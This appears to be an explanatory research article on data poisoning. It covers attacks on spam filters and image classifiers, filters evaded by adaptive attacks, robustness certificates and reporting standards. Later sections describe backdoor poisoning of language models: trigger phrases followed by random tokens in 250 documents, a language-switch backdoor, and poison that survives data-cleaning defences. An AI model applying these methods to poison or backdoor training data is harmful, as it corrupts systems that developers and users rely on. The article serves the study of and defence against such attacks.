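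Attackers who don't know the victim's model often optimise their poison against a substitute. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Poison made for logistic regression or a simple network did much less damage to other models, while poison made for a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) worked on all the models they tried. Damage to the substitute therefore doesn't prove that the poison would do as much damage to the real victim. If researchers retrain the real victim on the poison, the damage they measure is a valid lower bound on what the best attack could do, however they found the poison.

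Finally, an attack can overfit the examples used to optimise it. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the test set, and they choose among many candidate attacks by test error. Their figures are valid for an attacker who wants errors on the test emails, but the same poison may do less damage on new ones. Lu and colleagues instead set aside 30% of the training images to optimise their attack and measured the damage on separate test images.

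### Defences tested only against weak attacks

Koh and colleagues studied five filters that remove unusual training examples. Each filter removed 5% of each class based on one measure: distance from the class average, position along the line between the two class averages, loss, distance from the main directions of variation in the data, or distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour. None of the existing attacks they tested could evade these filters, so a defender who relied on those tests would have considered the filters safe.

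They then designed attacks to evade the filters. The table shows the spam filter's error with 3% added poison, or about 124 emails. The attacker doesn't know which of the five filters the victim uses, so each figure is the lowest error across all five.

| Attack | Error |
|---|---|
| No poison | 3% |
| Earlier gradient attack, kept within the filters' limits | At most 10% |
| Earlier minimax attack, with improved rounding | 10.0% |
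| Improved gradient attack | 18.3% |
| Attack through chosen parameters | 22.5% |
| Improved minimax attack | 23.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from putting many poison points in the same place. A filter that looks for isolated points won't remove a point with five near-copies beside it. Koh and colleagues also proved that this needn't weaken the attack. If the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, two distinct points, one per class, can make an SVM or logistic regression learn any parameters that a larger variety of points could produce. This means the attacker can optimise two emails instead of 124. The proof allows fractional numbers of copies, so a real attack may need some rounding.

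The attack that chooses parameters first also avoids much of the nonconvexity. The attacker picks "decoy" parameters that have a high test error but fit the clean training data fairly well, then searches for poison points that make training return those parameters. With the parameters fixed, the products of data and parameters are linear in the data, and for an SVM with a given split of poison between the classes, the search is convex. This attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the improved gradient attack took 286 minutes.

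On images of the digits 1 and 7, the improved gradient attack with 3% poison hardly changed the error. On its own, this result could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. But Steinhardt and colleagues had approximate certificates of robustness for this dataset with up to 5% poison, even when the victim computes the class averages from poisoned data. These certificates are much better evidence of robustness than the failed attack.

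With 30% poison, the same gradient attack raised the error by 1.1 points when it treated the filters as fixed and by 7.5 points when it updated them as the poison changed. Steinhardt and colleagues' specialised attack raised it by 39 points. A defender who saw only the weakest result would have underestimated the possible damage by a factor of at least 35.

Defences for language models face the same problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one that uses another model to paraphrase every example.

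### Neural networks looked more robust than they were

Early attacks barely affected the accuracy of neural networks. Lu and colleagues compared several of them with their own new attack, adding 3% poison to full image datasets. The new attack trains a second network to generate all the poison together, using a gradient that accounts for how the victim's weights respond. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

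| Victim | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18 (a deeper network), CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

On handwritten digits, the new attack did 12 times as much damage to the convolutional network as the best earlier one. But the paper's own results prove that some figures in the last column are below the optimum. When the attacker took 20 steps for each step of the victim's training, the loss rose from 1.50 to 1.71 points for the three-layer network and from 2.79 to 3.06 for logistic regression. This took ten times the computation of the standard setting.

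Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, again improved on earlier attacks and found that an attacker can make training return a chosen set of parameters only if the share of poison exceeds a threshold. At those parameters, the gradients from the poison have to cancel the gradient from the clean data. For example, if the average clean gradient has size 0.2 and each poison point can contribute at most 4 in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least one poison point for every 20 clean ones. With less poison, the attacker can't reach those parameters but may reach others that do just as much damage, so the threshold doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy.

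By 2025, Engstrom and colleagues' attack could reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 10 points, even under standard training. Their attacker changed existing images instead of adding new ones and targeted a different network, so better optimisation may not explain the whole difference from Lu and colleagues' 5.54 points. Still, treating the 2022 figures as the limit for neural networks would have been a mistake.

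Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to $\epsilon^a$, where $\epsilon$ is the poison share and $a$ changed with model size and training time. Since the poison was random, an optimised attack could do more damage with the same share of poison.

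Their theory also shows why extrapolating from one budget to another is risky. In a simplified regression model with many extreme data values, the exponent depends on how much data there is relative to the number of parameters. For one data distribution, the exponent is 0.6 when the two grow together and 1.33 when data is plentiful. Reducing the poison tenfold would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second.

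### Certificates that are valid but loose

Exact certificates are available only for small problems or special models. For larger networks, researchers can compute incomplete certificates, whose guarantees are always true but may be much weaker than necessary. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to compute them called Abstract Gradient Training.

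The method follows an ordinary training run and keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value poison could produce. At each step, it bounds the gradient of every example, allowing for both poison in the current batch and the effects of earlier poison. It then widens each parameter's interval to cover the case where the attacker changes whichever $n$ examples would move that parameter furthest. After training, it checks which predictions stay the same for all parameter values inside the intervals.

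These intervals can be far too wide because they treat each parameter separately. Suppose a poisoned example can raise either $w_1$ or $w_2$ by 1, but not both. The intervals allow both to rise, so they give an upper bound of 2 on the increase in the score $w_1+w_2$, when the true maximum is 1.

The error can also grow during training. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, the step size is 0.1 and earlier poison has left $w$ somewhere between −1 and 1. The gradient is $w$, so a clean step multiplies $w$ by 0.9 and shrinks the range to between −0.9 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as if they varied independently, so it combines a weight of 1 with a gradient of −1 and gets an upper limit of 1.1. After 50 clean steps, the true range is about ±0.005, but the interval is about ±117.

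To get useful guarantees, the victim therefore often has to train with larger batches or for fewer epochs than usual. The certificate was useful for a retinal scan classifier that was trained further to recognise a new disease from possibly mislabelled images. With up to about 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000 images, the classifier was still guaranteed to be more accurate than it was before the extra training. This budget is per batch, so we can't compare it directly with a budget for the whole dataset.

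On handwritten digits, voting among 3,000 separately trained models gave guarantees at least as strong in every setting tested, although this requires replacing the victim with that ensemble. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a later version of the framework, suggests combining the two approaches.

The looseness is clearest on the small datasets where Sosnin and colleagues used their exact solver. In every experiment, the incomplete methods guaranteed only that accuracy would be at least 0%. That is true of any model and doesn't mean that an attack could make every prediction wrong.

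Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with simple attacks on a model of household electricity use. The poisoned training runs stayed close to the clean one, well inside the intervals that Abstract Gradient Training computed. The attacks chose their examples at random, so stronger attacks might have moved the parameters further. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from weak attacks and how much from loose intervals.

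### Does hardness protect the victim?

NP-hardness doesn't stop an attacker who needs less than the maximum damage. If the most damaging attack would lower accuracy by 30 points and the attacker needs to lower it by 10, a method that achieves a third of the maximum is enough.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made language models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a trigger phrase, without using bilevel optimisation. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding 250 of these documents to the training data was enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds for each setting. For the largest model, the poison made up only 0.00016% of the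 training tokens.

The attack's success with 250 documents proves that these models need at most that many. The same attack didn't work with 100, but a better set of 100 documents might. The number needed was nearly constant across model sizes for this particular attack, but the true minimum could change with model size. The result also doesn't show that 250 documents can lower a model's overall accuracy. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than most backdoor research to measure a general decline in quality.

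Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that another attack, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually became less successful as training continued on clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar effect for poison placed in public discussions. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the figures were 63.9% and 56.5%. In models with 709 million or more parameters, less than 15% of the original effect remained after this training. An attack's reported strength therefore depends on whether researchers measure it before or after instruction training.

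Computational hardness can protect a victim if the attacker needs nearly the maximum damage or has to reach an exact target. But attackers can often relax the target. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for very damaging model parameters and missing them sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching less damaging ones.

Hardness can be a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a guarantee has to rule out every attack. Computing the exact worst case means finding the damage done by the best attack, so a defender may have to accept a loose certificate or none at all.

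### What to report

A report of attack strength should describe the victim's whole training procedure, the changes the attacker may make, whether the budget applies to each batch or to the whole dataset, and the size of the training set. Lu and colleagues found that two earlier attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even though the poison stayed at 3%, so a result on 1,000 images may not hold for 60,000.

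Readers also need to know what the attacker knew, especially about the test data and the random seed. The researchers should retrain from scratch on the final, valid poisoned data and report the result of every run, because an average alone can hide the fact that an attack worked in only a few runs.

A report on a defence should include attacks designed to evade it, along with how much computation and how many restarts they used. If a certificate exists for the same victim and budget, the report should also give its bound next to the attack's result.

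For the spam filter, such a report could state that an attacker who adds 3% poisoned emails can raise the error from 3% to at least 23.7%, whichever of the five defences the victim uses. It would also state that the attacker knows the clean training data, the training method and the test emails, and that the attack does not establish an upper limit on the error.
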